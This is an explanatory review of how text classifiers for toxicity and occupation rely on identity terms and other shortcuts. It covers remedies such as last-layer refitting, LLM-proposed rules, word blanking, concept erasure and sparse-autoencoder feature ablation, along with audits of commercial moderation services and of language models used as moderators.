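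Refitting the last layer isn't always sufficient. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, note that a network can discard important information before the last layer. They got significantly better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks by using features from all layers. When Ravuru and Srivastava tried DFR on MNLI with automatically found groups, BERT's worst-group accuracy fell from 62% to 38%. They suggest that a fixed network with a new last layer can't handle cues spread over three classes, whereas identity terms are concentrated in one class, toxic comments. With Kirichenko's penalty, BERT's overall accuracy on MNLI ranged from 52% to 80% between training runs, so Ravuru and Srivastava used a different penalty in their main experiments.

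### Letting a language model propose the cues

DFR still requires people to decide which groups to mark and to mark them in some of the comments. UNMASK (Ravuru and Srivastava, August 2026) tries to avoid both steps. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o reads small batches of comments without their labels and proposes surface patterns that shouldn't matter for the task. It writes each pattern as a line of Python code that is true or false for any comment, such as a check for any word from a short list. On Civil Comments, it proposed 1,695 patterns. UNMASK then removed near-duplicates and repaired or rejected faulty code, leaving 223 rules.

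The program then runs every rule on a balanced sample of 5,000 training comments and looks for rules that match one label more often than the other. A rule must pass a significance test, corrected for the number of rules tested, and have an odds ratio of at least 1.5. It must pass again on comments the program had set aside. Of the rules that pass, the program keeps the ten with the best combination of strength, coverage and precision.

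As with the cues in MNLI, the program then tests whether the classifier relies on each rule. It first checks whether the classifier predicts "toxic" more often on harmless comments that match the rule than on those that don't. GPT-4o then minimally edits matching comments so that they no longer match the rule but should keep their label, and another language model, Qwen3-32B, checks the edits. The classifier counts as relying on a rule if the edits significantly lower its probability for the toxic label, by more than 3 percentage points on average. A human reviewer read 50 of the accepted edits to Civil Comments and judged that 49 had kept their label.

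BERT relied on all ten rules. Six contain words for the benchmark's identities, and a seventh covers racism and sexism as topics. The other three detect frequent use of "you", interjections, and insults such as "idiot" and "stupid". Removing words about sexual orientation lowered BERT's toxicity probability by 49 points, and removing religious words lowered it by 43. These figures are upper limits on the effect of those words, because an edit often removed several cues at once.

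The insults had the largest effect, 67 points, but an insult is often the abuse itself, so it hardly counts as a shortcut. The edits are supposed to avoid this problem by keeping the label the same, but even if a comment remains toxic, removing the insult can make it much milder, and a lower toxicity score would then be correct.

In the last stage, the program balances the comments for each rule by label and by whether they match the rule. It then combines the balanced sets and refits the last layer. For BERT, the researchers left out the interjection rule, which had failed a stricter test where the edits removed only the interjection cue.

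### What the rules add

With the rules, BERT's worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, while its average accuracy fell from 92.6% to 91.0%. RoBERTa's worst-group accuracy rose from 55.7% to 72.1%. These figures are averages over three training runs. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that the rules can replace human marking, since DFR with hand-marked groups had reached 70.1%. The evidence supports only a tie between the rules and hand-marking. Kirichenko's classifier had started from 55.6%, so hand-marked groups raised its score by 14.5 points, slightly more than the 12.9 points BERT gained with the rules.

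Ordinary BERT again did worst on toxic comments about Christians, so the improvement from 59% must mean that the new classifier misses far fewer of them. If average accuracy covers the whole test set, its fall of 1.6 points means about 2,100 more errors. As with balanced labels, the extra errors are probably harmless comments that the new classifier wrongly flags.

To find out whether all this machinery is necessary, the researchers also defined the groups in simpler ways and refitted BERT's last layer as before:

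| How the cues were found | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No groups (ordinary training) | 59.0% | 92.6% |
| Ten words with the highest PMI | 64.8% | 90.4% |
| High-PMI words that pass the statistical tests | 68.2% | 90.5% |
| GPT-4o's rules without the tests | 65.1% | 89.7% |
| UNMASK | 71.8% | 91.0% |

PMI, the word statistic that exposed the football problem in the sexist tweets, found only insults in Civil Comments and missed all eight identities. This is a serious weakness in a method for finding shortcuts. UNMASK's rules covered six of the eight identities.

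Balancing on the high-PMI words tested still produced about 9 of the 13 points. Balancing comments by whether they contain "idiot" can't do much to separate mentions of gay people from toxicity, but it gives toxic comments more influence on the last layer, so these 9 points most likely come mainly from balancing the labels. The other 3.7 points are the better estimate of what UNMASK's rules contribute.

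Refitting the last layer also worked better for BERT than the other remedies the researchers tried with these rules. Fine-tuning the whole model on the balanced groups gave 67.0%. SCER, a 2026 method that discourages the model from using the direction in its activations that corresponds to a cue, gave 67.1%. Erasing the cues from the activations gave 65.4%.

### Fewer false positives and a lower score

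The ranking of the cues reversed when the researchers used product of experts (PoE). This method resembles Zhou's training beside a dialect-only model, except that the small model's only input is which cues a comment contains. Worst-group accuracy was 66.0% with UNMASK's rules and 69.3% with the high-PMI words (the insults), which therefore seem to have been the better choice for PoE.

For each of the 16 groups, Ravuru and Srivastava then compared the classifier's accuracy using UNMASK's rules with its average accuracy using the three simpler ways of finding cues. With UNMASK's rules, the classifier was 0.1 to 6.1 points more accurate on harmless comments about each of the eight identities, and it improved most on those about black and LGBTQ people. But it was 0.9 to 5.9 points less accurate on toxic comments about each identity. Averaged over the 16 groups, the methods' accuracies were within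 0.6 points of each other.

For a platform that worries about silencing black and gay people, the classifier with the lower worst-group accuracy is therefore the better one. It wrongly flags fewer harmless comments about them, and it scores worse because the group it does worst on consists of toxic comments. A platform that worries more about abuse getting through would choose the other classifier. We also can't tell from accuracy at a single threshold whether the classifier has become better at separating toxic comments from harmless ones or just less likely to flag any comment that mentions a group. The BPSN and BNSP AUCs would help, since neither depends on a threshold.

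### What a rule cannot express

The two identities that UNMASK's rules missed are "male" and "female". A likely reason is that comments mentioning men or women are toxic less often than those mentioning most of the other identities, so a rule for either would be only weakly linked to the label and would rank below the top ten. But these are the two most frequently mentioned identities in the test data, with about 26,000 harmless mentions between them, so even a modest false positive rate affects many comments. The 10.0% rate for women in the earlier table amounts to about 1,400 comments.

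Each cue also has to be something a line of code can check. Ravuru and Srivastava say their program can't find topic, style or cues that depend on meaning. A rule can check for "kitchen", "oven" and "recipe", but it will miss a comment about housework that uses none of those words. The crowdworkers could recognise a comment about gay marriage however its author phrased it.

Testing also requires the human marks. UNMASK refits the classifier without them, but worst-group accuracy is measured on comments that people have marked. A developer with a new, unmarked collection could use UNMASK to refit a classifier, but would not know for which groups accuracy had improved.

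## Gendered words in classifiers that guess an occupation

Classifiers also take this kind of shortcut outside abuse detection. Recruiting software often has to infer a person's occupation from an online profile. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) trained classifiers for this task and found that the classifiers recognised female surgeons less often than male ones.

### Recognising a surgeon

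The researchers searched a public copy of the web for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and a job title. This gave them 397,340 biographies in 28 occupations, from professor (118,400) to rapper (1,406). They used the title as the label and removed the first sentence, so the classifier had to predict the occupation from the rest. They inferred gender from the pronouns, which limits the study to people described as "he" or "she".

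An occupation's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of its members that the classifier recognises, or one minus the false negative rate. The gender gap is the difference between two such rates:

Gap = TPR_women − TPR_men

A logistic regression on the words in each biography correctly identified 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 percentage points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. Out of 1,000 such surgeons, the classifier would identify about 606 of the 854 men and 80 of the 146 women. Women would then be only 11.6% of the surgeons it identified, so a recruiter who relied on it would see a profession even more male than it is. The classifier always picks an occupation, so each female surgeon it misses is also a false positive for another occupation.

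The gaps closely followed the share of women in each occupation, with a correlation of 0.85 across the 28 occupations. In occupations where men were the minority, the classifier tended to miss the men.

We would expect this from a classifier that uses gender as evidence. Suppose the rest of a biography fits a surgeon and a physician equally well, and half of all physicians are women (an invented figure). If the biography uses "she", the odds of surgeon against physician are 0.146 to 0.5, which gives a 23% probability of surgeon. If it uses "he", the odds are 0.854 to 0.5, which gives 63%. The classifier calls the man a surgeon and the woman a physician, even though their biographies are otherwise identical.

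To check whether pronouns affected the predictions, De-Arteaga and colleagues removed first names from the test biographies and swapped the pronouns. The logistic regression changed its predicted occupation for 5.5% of the biographies, a recurrent neural network for 4.6%, and a classifier that averages word vectors for 12.2%. For example, some female rappers were classified as "model" until "she" was changed to "he".

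### Deleting names and pronouns

The researchers removed first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mrs" from all the biographies, because these words reveal gender, and retrained the classifiers. Accuracy stayed roughly the same and the gaps shrank, but some remained very large. The correlation between an occupation's gap and its share of women fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

Other words still reveal gender. To measure how much, the researchers trained classifiers to guess gender from the edited biographies. They used equal numbers of women and men from each of 21 occupations so that occupation alone couldn't predict gender. A logistic regression guessed correctly 65.5% of the time and a neural network 68.2%, where chance is 50%. The network's attention was highest on "women", "husband", "mother", "woman" and "female". The occupation classifier's attention to "women" also increased once the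 pronouns were removed. Attention is weak evidence that a word affects a decision, but it fits the other results. There are far too many words that correlate with gender to delete them all.

Some of the remaining gap may not come from a shortcut. De-Arteaga and colleagues note that men and women may have different specialisms within an occupation, or describe themselves differently. Even a classifier that used only medical vocabulary could then recognise one group more easily. This makes the gap harder to interpret than error rates on template sentences.

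### Blanking the words that keep company with an identity

Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022), in *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, tried deleting the stand-ins as well. Their method, D-BIAS, looks for words that often occur together with an identity term in the training texts. It uses the PMI measure from the football example, but between two words instead of a word and a label, and rescales it to run from −1 to 1:

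nPMI(w, a) = PMI(w, a) / −log P(w, a)

P(w, a) is the share of texts (or sentences) that contain both the word w and the identity term a. Suppose, using invented numbers, that "gay" occurs in 0.5% of comments, "homophobia" in 0.1%, and both in 0.08%. The two occur together 160 times as often as they would by chance, which gives a PMI of 7.3 and an nPMI of about 0.71. D-BIAS blanks out the identity terms and every word whose nPMI with any of them reaches a threshold, using the blank symbol from BERT's pretraining. It then fine-tunes BERT on the blanked texts. The researchers chose the threshold that gave the best accuracy on validation data.

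The table shows the results on the biographies. The typical gap is the root mean square of the gaps for the 28 occupations. The last two rows are for methods, explained below, that remove gender from the model's activations.

| Method | Accuracy | Typical gap | Correlation of gap with share of women |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BERT | 86.0% | 14.5 points | 0.82 |
| Identity words blanked | 85.9% | 10.3 points | 0.72 |
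| Random 30% of words blanked | 85.4% | 11.0 points | 0.74 |
| D-BIAS | 84.4% | 8.8 points | 0.73 |
| INLP | 85.0% | 11.3 points | 0.80 |
| R-LACE | 85.1% | 11.7 points | 0.79 |

D-BIAS has the smallest gap, but simple deletion achieved about three quarters of its reduction with almost no loss of accuracy. Blanking words at random did nearly as well as deletion, so it is hard to attribute most of the improvement to the choice of words. The loss of accuracy under D-BIAS is understandable, because Panda and colleagues found that "software" is associated with men's biographies and "yoga" with women's, and a classifier needs those words to recognise software engineers and yoga teachers.

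D-BIAS made a much bigger difference on the Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity. Ordinary BERT flagged as toxic nearly every harmless template sentence containing "gay" or "homosexual". Its false positive rate averaged 7.3% over about 50 identity terms. Deleting those terms from the training comments gave a rate of 7.7%, while D-BIAS cut it to 1.8%. For "homosexual", D-BIAS lowered the rate from nearly 100% to about 30%.

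The paper gives two figures for how often the classifier wrongly flags harmless sentences containing "gay" as toxic after D-BIAS, 38% in the text and about 18% in a caption. Both are more than 60% lower than the rate for ordinary BERT, which flagged every sentence with the word, but only the lower figure fits the reported accuracy of 83% on these sentences. About half of them are harmless, so wrongly flagging 38% of those would limit accuracy to 81%. If 18% is right, the classifier must also have missed about 16% of the toxic sentences, all of which ordinary BERT had caught.

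### Why deletion failed on the comments

Panda and colleagues blame pretraining, which leaves BERT associating "gay" with the words that often appear near it. In the Wikipedia comments, these include slurs, "sucks" and "die". Fine-tuning on comments with "gay" blanked out still teaches the classifier that these nearby words are toxic, and the association may carry over to "gay" itself. They cite an earlier study in which deletion did reduce bias in a model that started from random weights. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it.

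It also matters that the terms were deleted only from the training texts. The test sentences must still have contained them, because error rates still differed widely between terms after the deletion, and the template sentences are otherwise identical. De-Arteaga's recurrent network behaved similarly. Even after training without the word "she", it gave the word a great deal of attention in test biographies, because its word vectors had come from other text. Kennedy's team, by contrast, reduced false positives by deleting group names from both the training and test texts.

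A milder version of D-BIAS blanked the associated words only in comments that mention the identity term, and the rates for "gay" and "homosexual" stayed high. Apparently the method has to blank the insults in the other comments too, which is a drastic step for a toxicity classifier.

The changes were smaller on real held-out comments. The average false positive rate for comments that mention a group fell from 3.6% to 1.7%, and the rate for "homosexual" fell from 8.2% to 3.5%. Overall accuracy fell from 98.4% to 98.1%, or about 120 more errors in 32,000 comments. The extra errors are presumably mostly missed abuse, since the classifier flagged fewer harmless comments about these groups.

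### Projecting out a direction

Concept erasure leaves the text alone and changes the activations, the lists of numbers with which the model represents it. INLP, a method from 2020, trains a linear classifier to predict gender from the activations. The classifier's weights define a direction w, along which biographies of women and men differ. If w has length 1, the method replaces each activation x with

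x′ = x − (w·x)w

For example, if w is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (3, 1), then w·x is 2.6 and x′ is (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along w. INLP then trains another gender classifier on the new activations, removes its direction too, and repeats this several times. R-LACE, from 2022, trains a projection against a linear classifier to find the one that prevents even the best linear classifier from recovering gender. It needs to remove fewer directions than INLP.

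Both methods left larger gaps on the biographies than deletion did and hardly changed the correlation with gender balance. Panda's team copied the results for both methods from the R-LACE paper rather than running them, so small differences mean little. The gaps probably remain because these methods make women's and men's biographies look alike on average across the whole collection, which doesn't guarantee that the biographies of female and male surgeons look alike. Concept erasure also did worse than refitting the last layer when Ravuru and Srivastava tried it on Civil Comments.

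These methods also need texts labelled for gender, so somebody has to suspect gender first.

### Switching off features by hand

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tried to remove a shortcut without having labels for it or suspecting in advance what it was. They trained a classifier only on biographies of male professors and female nurses. Gender predicts occupation perfectly in this training set, so reweighting or balancing the data cannot separate the two. The test set had equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses.

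The classifier was a linear one on top of Pythia-70M, a small language model. To find out what it relied on, the researchers used sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list:

x ≈ b + Σ f_i v_i

Each direction v_i is called a feature, f_i measures how active it is in a given text, and b is a constant. Training rewards an accurate sum and penalises activity, so most features are inactive in any one text. Researchers hope that each feature then stands for something a person can recognise, which a network's individual neurons rarely do.

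Their method, SHIFT, estimates how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy and keeps those with the largest effects, 67 in this case. A person then looks at the passages where each feature is most active and the words it makes more likely, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the task. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant, including features that promote female-associated words in biographies of women. SHIFT sets these 55 to zero and, as an optional last step, retrains the classifier on the same biased biographies with those features still off.

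The table shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's profession and how often it matched their gender (counting an output of "professor" as male). A classifier that ignores gender should match it about 50% of the time.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before SHIFT | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After SHIFT and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
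| 55 features chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced biographies | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The first row implies that the original classifier got about 99% of male professors and female nurses right, but only about 25% of female professors and male nurses. After SHIFT and retraining, it got about 95% and 91% right, respectively. These results are close to those from training on balanced data, even though SHIFT and the retraining used no examples of female professors or male nurses.

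### Can a person recognise the unwanted features?

SHIFT depends on somebody noticing which features are irrelevant. In this experiment, features chosen by hand gave the same average accuracy as features chosen with gender labels, and higher accuracy on the worst-performing group. When the researchers tried the same procedure with neurons, they could interpret almost none of them and gave up.

But this was an easy test of a person's judgement. The researchers had built the training set around gender and knew what to look for, and features for female-associated words are among the easiest to recognise. "Yoga" or "software" would be harder to judge, because each is evidence of both gender and occupation. The paper also doesn't report the effect of switching off 55 of the 67 features at random.

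Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, replaced the human judge with a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its judgements agreed only moderately with the researchers' labels, even after they adjusted the instructions, with a kappa of 0.44 for whether a feature concerns gender and 0.58 for profession. It often missed features related to the concept. Scores with and without this judge's filtering had a correlation of 0.81, so the filtering changed the autoencoders' ranking fairly little.

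The standard version of the test therefore dropped the judge. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a set of tests for sparse autoencoders, choose the features with a classifier trained on gender labels. They use four pairs of occupations, such as surgeon and psychologist, and four pairs of product categories in which the unwanted cue is the review's sentiment. The score is the share of the possible improvement that switching off the features achieves:

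S = (A_after − A_before) / (A_ideal − A_before)

Here A is accuracy on balanced data, and A_ideal is the accuracy of a classifier trained on the intended label. By this formula, SHIFT without retraining scored (88.5 − 61.9)/(93.0 − 61.9), or 0.86.

Later scores are much lower. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) measured 0.17 for a widely used autoencoder with ten features switched off and 0.35 with 500. The comparison is rough because the language model and tasks differ, and Marks's team used autoencoders throughout the model instead of at one layer. Still, classifying professors and nurses may have been an unusually favourable case.

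One obstacle is that a concept may not have a feature of its own. Karvonen and colleagues found that most designs scored worse as the number of features grew, probably because broad features split into narrow ones. A related problem is absorption, in which a narrow feature activates in place of a broad one on some inputs. For instance, a feature for words beginning with S may be active on 95% of them and inactive on the rest for no apparent reason. Similarly, a feature for women could stay inactive on "mother" if another feature already represents mothers. Someone who switched off the first feature would think they had removed the concept, but the classifier could still use the second.

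The test is also unreliable. Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on artificial data whose true features were known, and built a perfect one by hand for comparison. With ten features switched off, 11 of the 35 scored higher than the perfect one. With 50 or more switched off, better autoencoders tended to score lower. This casts doubt on comparisons that rely on the test, such as those in *Ensembling Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) and *Aligned Training* (2026), and Chanin advises against using it. The original SHIFT result doesn't depend on this score, because Marks and colleagues directly measured the classifier's accuracy on real biographies.

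Other researchers have used the same biographies without having people judge the features. *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) chose features by their effect on gender accuracy and reports a 12.5% increase in worst-group accuracy from autoencoders specialised for rare concepts. This is useful evidence about autoencoders, but it doesn't show whether a person would have found the same features.

### Removing the concept during training

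SHIFT switches features off after the classifier has learned to use them. Concept ablation fine-tuning projects the unwanted directions out during fine-tuning, so the model has to learn the task from other cues. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning* reports that this reduces reliance on a cue even when it is present in every training example, as gender was in the professor and nurse data.

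*Steering Fine-Tuning Generalization with Targeted Concept Ablation* (Casademunt, 2025) reports that its method completely removed the unwanted correlation in a gender bias task. The method succeeded in only 10 of 16 cases when the model had to answer one multiple-choice question and ignore another. Gender may again be the easier concept to isolate. The method still needs someone to identify the unwanted directions.

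### Correcting answers without knowing the cue

In *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026) asked the language model Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge summaries showed each of 16 diseases for which the patient's gender should not affect the answer. Changing a single gendered word changed between 9.7% and 53.5% of the answers, depending on the disease.

Their correction measures how strongly the model favours "yes" over "no" at each layer and compares an early layer with the last one, without looking for gender. If both layers favour the same answer and the preference has clearly grown, the method raises that answer's score. If both favour "yes" but the preference has hardly grown, it lowers the score for "yes". If the two layers favour different answers, it leaves the scores unchanged.

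This corrected 17.7% of the model's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. On the documents available for a direct comparison, it corrected 146 more answers than it made wrong. The net gains were 3 and 19 answers for two activation steering methods, which add a direction to the model's activations and need pairs of training texts that differ in the cue.

The share of answers that changed with the gender word also fell, from 35.1% to 21.5% for diabetes and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension. Hospitals rarely know in advance which cues sway a model, so a method that doesn't require this knowledge is attractive to them. However, more than a third of the hypertension answers still depended on the irrelevant gender word.

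## Commercial moderation services and language models as moderators

Most of the classifiers described so far were research models trained on a single dataset. Many websites instead send each comment to a service run by a company such as Google, Amazon or OpenAI, which returns scores for categories such as "hate" and "insult". Jigsaw had published the problem with identity terms in sentences such as "I am a gay man" by 2018, but tests from 2024 still found it in all five services examined.

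### Testing a service from outside

Outsiders can't see a commercial service's training data or weights, so they run black-box audits, in which they send the service texts they choose and study the scores it returns. *Lost in Moderation* audited five services this way, using about five million queries between March and August 2024.

The audit covered Amazon Comprehend, Google's Natural Language API, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator, OpenAI's moderation service and Jigsaw's Perspective. Google's model was based on PaLM 2 and dated from August 2023. OpenAI's was text-moderation-001, from March 2023, and OpenAI has since moved to a newer model. Amazon, Microsoft and Jigsaw gave no date or version for their models, so outsiders cannot tell exactly which versions were audited. Jigsaw did describe Perspective's model as multilingual and based on BERT.

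The auditors used four datasets. Civil Comments and HateXplain contain mostly open abuse. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) contains posts that imply stereotypes. ToxiGen contains machine-written sentences about demographic groups, and its hateful examples mostly avoid slurs. From Civil Comments and ToxiGen, the auditors kept only texts that all annotators labeled the same way, which should make these two sets easier to classify than ordinary comments.

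Each cell gives the false positive rate and then the false negative rate, in per cent:

| Service | Civil Comments | HateXplain | SBIC | ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | 7.5 / 8.1 | 44.2 / 20.0 | 12.9 / 25.1 | 7.2 / 51.9 |
| Google | 58.4 / 1.8 | 76.8 / 4.0 | 50.3 / 22.4 | 39.1 / 35.5 |
| Microsoft | 20.4 / 28.1 | 61.2 / 10.3 | 32.0 / 42.0 | 16.4 / 63.9 |
| OpenAI | 17.1 / 25.6 | 41.1 / 8.9 | 9.0 / 53.4 | 5.6 / 33.2 |
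| Perspective | 3.3 / 20.9 | 42.3 / 20.6 | 21.8 / 55.0 | 1.2 / 75.4 |

The 33% miss rate looks wrong. OpenAI's reported accuracy on ToxiGen was 70.3%, and half the sentences were hateful, so the service must have missed about 54% of the hateful ones.

Every service flagged at least 41% of the harmless HateXplain posts. Perspective flagged only 3.3% of the harmless Civil Comments posts, but its developer, Jigsaw, also published that dataset. Perspective's AUC was 0.97 on Civil Comments and between 0.70 and 0.83 on the other three datasets.

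Google's service produced the most extreme result for any group, flagging 385 of 400 ToxiGen sentences about Jewish people even though half of the 400 were harmless. Its false positive rates reached 99% for sentences about Jewish and disabled people.

Google's figures may reflect the auditors' choice of categories as much as any reaction to the groups. Google's service also scores topics, including "Religion & belief", "Health" and "Finance", and the auditors list these among its hate speech categories. They matched each service's categories to each dataset and used the highest score. If topic scores counted, a harmless sentence about Jews or disabled people would be flagged for being about religion or health. "Tax" and "weapon" were among the words that contributed most to Google's false positives, which fits this explanation.

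### Swapping one word

The auditors also replaced single words, as in the earlier template tests, and compared the scores:

Difference = s(sentence with the dominant group's term) − s(sentence with the marginalised group's term)

The auditors used 34 pairs of terms, such as "straight" and "gay", "Christian" and "Muslim", or "man" and "woman". Averaged over the services, "Being Christian is fun" scored 0.36 and "Being Muslim is fun" scored 0.42, a difference of −0.06. A negative difference means the marginalised group's term raises the score. The auditors made 25,738 sentence pairs from Dixon's templates and 9,190 from HateXplain posts.

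Terms for LGBTQ people raised the scores of all five services in both sets of sentences. The word "gay" raised scores by 0.24 on average, enough to lift a sentence from 0.3 to above a threshold of 0.5, while "LGBTQ+" raised them by only 0.05. The differences for women and black people were small, and terms for Latin Americans mostly scored lower than their white counterparts. OpenAI's scores changed least overall. Amazon's changed a lot when harmless sentences contained terms for Muslims and Jews, though its service had one of the lowest false positive rates on three of the four datasets.

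This comparison is the audit's best evidence that the services rely on identity terms, since nothing else in the sentence changes. But it can miss a reaction that both terms share. Google's service showed no large difference between "Muslim" and "Christian", which the auditors found hard to reconcile with its high false positive rates. A service that reacts to any mention of religion would produce both results.

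The problem with the word "gay" extends beyond these five services. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* reports that Perspective wrongly flagged hundreds of harmless texts about gay people, and that all but one of the detectors did badly on that group because of false positives.

### What the services flag and what they miss

The auditors also computed SHAP attribution scores for the texts each service misclassified. "Gay", "chinese", "muslim" and "christians" were among the five words that contributed most to OpenAI's false positives on ToxiGen, and "lucky" and "health" were among those that contributed most to its misses. SHAP did not reliably identify the worst classifiers in Balkır's comparison, so it helps that two of the auditors also read a sample of 928 false positives and 1,086 misses.

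Neutral sentences that mentioned a group made up between 6% (Perspective) and 27% (Microsoft) of the false positives. Another 9% to 35% described hateful topics or events without endorsing them. Counter-speech, in which somebody objects to hate, made up 6% to 9%, and reclaimed words up to 10%. Many of the rest contained slurs or swear words used without hatred. The auditors also thought some of the flagged texts were hateful after all, including 13% of Perspective's.

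They conclude that the services rely disproportionately on identity terms. The word swaps support this for some groups, especially gay people. Reading the errors suggests that the evidence is more mixed, because most of the misclassified texts contained something else that could have triggered the flag, such as a slur or a quoted insult.

Between 19% and 28% of the misses were implicit hate, and another 8% to 15% referred to the group by an invented or disguised name. One implicit example in ToxiGen links a person's worth to the amount of melanin in their skin without naming any race. A classifier that relies on group names will tend to miss such a sentence. The services also often missed hate against disabled, Asian and Latin American people, perhaps because their training data contained few examples of it.

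Audits of this kind are slow. Some services accepted only one query a second, and computing the SHAP scores for Microsoft and Perspective took two weeks of continuous requests. The EU's Digital Services Act gives approved researchers a right to data from very large platforms, but the auditors say this right does not cover separate moderation services such as Perspective.

### Perspective's closure

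Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017 and offered it for free. At its peak it processed 500 million requests a day, and the *New York Times* and Vox Media built it into their comment systems. It also became the usual measure of toxicity in research. In *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that use or study it. Of these, 83 tested Perspective itself, 50 used it to measure online discussion, 61 used it to evaluate language models, and 29 used it to filter training text.

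Jigsaw will end the service on 31 December 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. It cites advances in AI and lower demand for a standalone tool of this kind. Jigsaw will not help users move to another service.

The closure means that nobody can repeat a published measurement. Repeating one was already difficult because Jigsaw did not always announce when it retrained the model. *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023) rescored the outputs of older systems and found that toxicity figures published only months earlier had changed dramatically. Hartmann and colleagues recount that in one benchmark, about 10,000 texts went from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 went the other way. A fall in toxicity between two studies might therefore have come from a change in Perspective.

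Once Perspective closes, no one will be able to find out why it treated groups differently, either. Jigsaw never documented who its annotators were. Outsiders could show that the service overrated the toxicity of comments in a dialect, but they couldn't tell whether the cause was the annotators, their instructions or the choice of comments. Hartmann and colleagues ask Jigsaw to release the model versions and annotation guidelines before the closure.

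In the meantime they have saved Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. The archive gives new classifiers a fixed baseline, but it covers only those texts. A word-swap test needs scores for new sentences, so nobody will be able to run one on Perspective after December.

Hartmann and colleagues also argue that Perspective never deserved its central role. Perspective publicly defined a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive people away, but its annotators could apply the label for either reason alone. The service also read only the first 501 characters of a text, which its documentation did not mention. These are serious faults in a tool used to measure toxicity, but Hartmann and colleagues concede that we know so much about Perspective's faults partly because Jigsaw published data, model descriptions and its own bias tests, which its competitors mostly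 have not.

Detoxify is the most widely used open alternative. Its developers trained it on data from Jigsaw's competitions, so it reflects Jigsaw's idea of toxicity, and they warn of bias towards vulnerable minorities. But it did well in one test. *On the Role of Speech Data in Reducing Toxicity Detection Bias* (Bell, Coria Meglioli and colleagues, 2024) compared classifiers on 1,954 English and Spanish voice recordings. Detoxify, working from transcripts, had a lower false positive rate on recordings that mentioned a demographic group than on the others. A simple word list had a higher rate on recordings that mentioned a group, as did a classifier trained on speech but given only the transcript. Correcting the transcripts made almost no difference, so the bias came from the classifiers.

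OpenAI's moderation service is free too, but the company offers it under a name that always points to the latest model, so researchers who rely on it could run into the same problem with unannounced changes.

### Language models as moderators

Many platforms now ask a language model whether a post breaks their rules. Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested how often such models raise false alarms. The benchmark takes about 200 items from each of seven existing safety datasets, and half of the items are harmless. This balance matters because a model that flagged everything would get a perfect score on harmful items alone. The model must answer (A) to flag an item or (B) to leave it.

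Average false alarm rates ranged from 5.7% for OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini to 84.8% for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta. The newer gpt-5.4-mini raised false alarms on 9.7% of harmless items and missed 19.4% of harmful ones, compared with 24.9% missed by gpt-4.1-mini.

Even a 5.7% false positive rate would produce many wrong flags on a real platform. If 300 of 10,000 posts were harmful, a model with gpt-4.1-mini's error rates would correctly flag about 225 of them and wrongly flag about 550 harmless ones, so roughly seven in ten flagged posts would be harmless. The real share is probably lower, since some of the datasets contain harmless items written to provoke false alarms and most ordinary posts are easier to classify.

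In one of the harmless items, the writer describes coming out to their parents as both the hardest and the most freeing thing they had ever done. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B flagged it, and Gemma-2-9B did not. This doesn't establish that Llama and Mistral react to any mention of being gay. Llama also flagged every harmless item in a dataset about everyday moral judgements, which has nothing to do with demographic groups.

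The sentence comes from ToxiGen, the only one of the seven datasets made up of statements about groups. If a model reacts to identity terms, its false alarm rate should be higher on ToxiGen than on the other six. The third column is an average of Hu's separate figures for those six datasets.

| Model | False alarms on ToxiGen | False alarms on the other six | Misses on ToxiGen |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
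| Llama-3.1-8B | 94% | 83% | 1% |
| Mistral-7B | 61% | 37% | 0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33% | 26% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 19% | 19% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12% | 16% | 28% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 1% | 11% | 72% |

Only Mistral did much worse on the statements about groups, and even its rate was slightly higher, at 65%, on Aegis, a general safety dataset. Llama had little room to get worse. The two Qwen models showed no sign of reacting to group names in particular. OLMo flagged hardly anything and missed most of the hateful statements, including one in favor of barring disabled children from public schools.

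These comparisons are rough because each ToxiGen rate is based on about 100 harmless sentences, and there is no matching set of sentences without the group names. Still, the comparisons show that Llama's 94% is poor evidence of a shortcut based on identity terms.

Much of Llama's behaviour may come from a preference for answering (A). When Hu swapped the two letters, Llama's false alarm rate fell from 100% to 42% on the moral judgements and from 97% to 33% on XSTest, a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous. Hu did not run this test on ToxiGen. A platform could at least try both orders before trusting a model's verdicts.

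Platforms can also send a model's least confident decisions to human reviewers. Removing the least confident half lowered Gemma's error rate on the remaining items from 17.3% to 8.4%. Llama's fell only from 46.4% to 33.2%, because many of its false alarms had high confidence.

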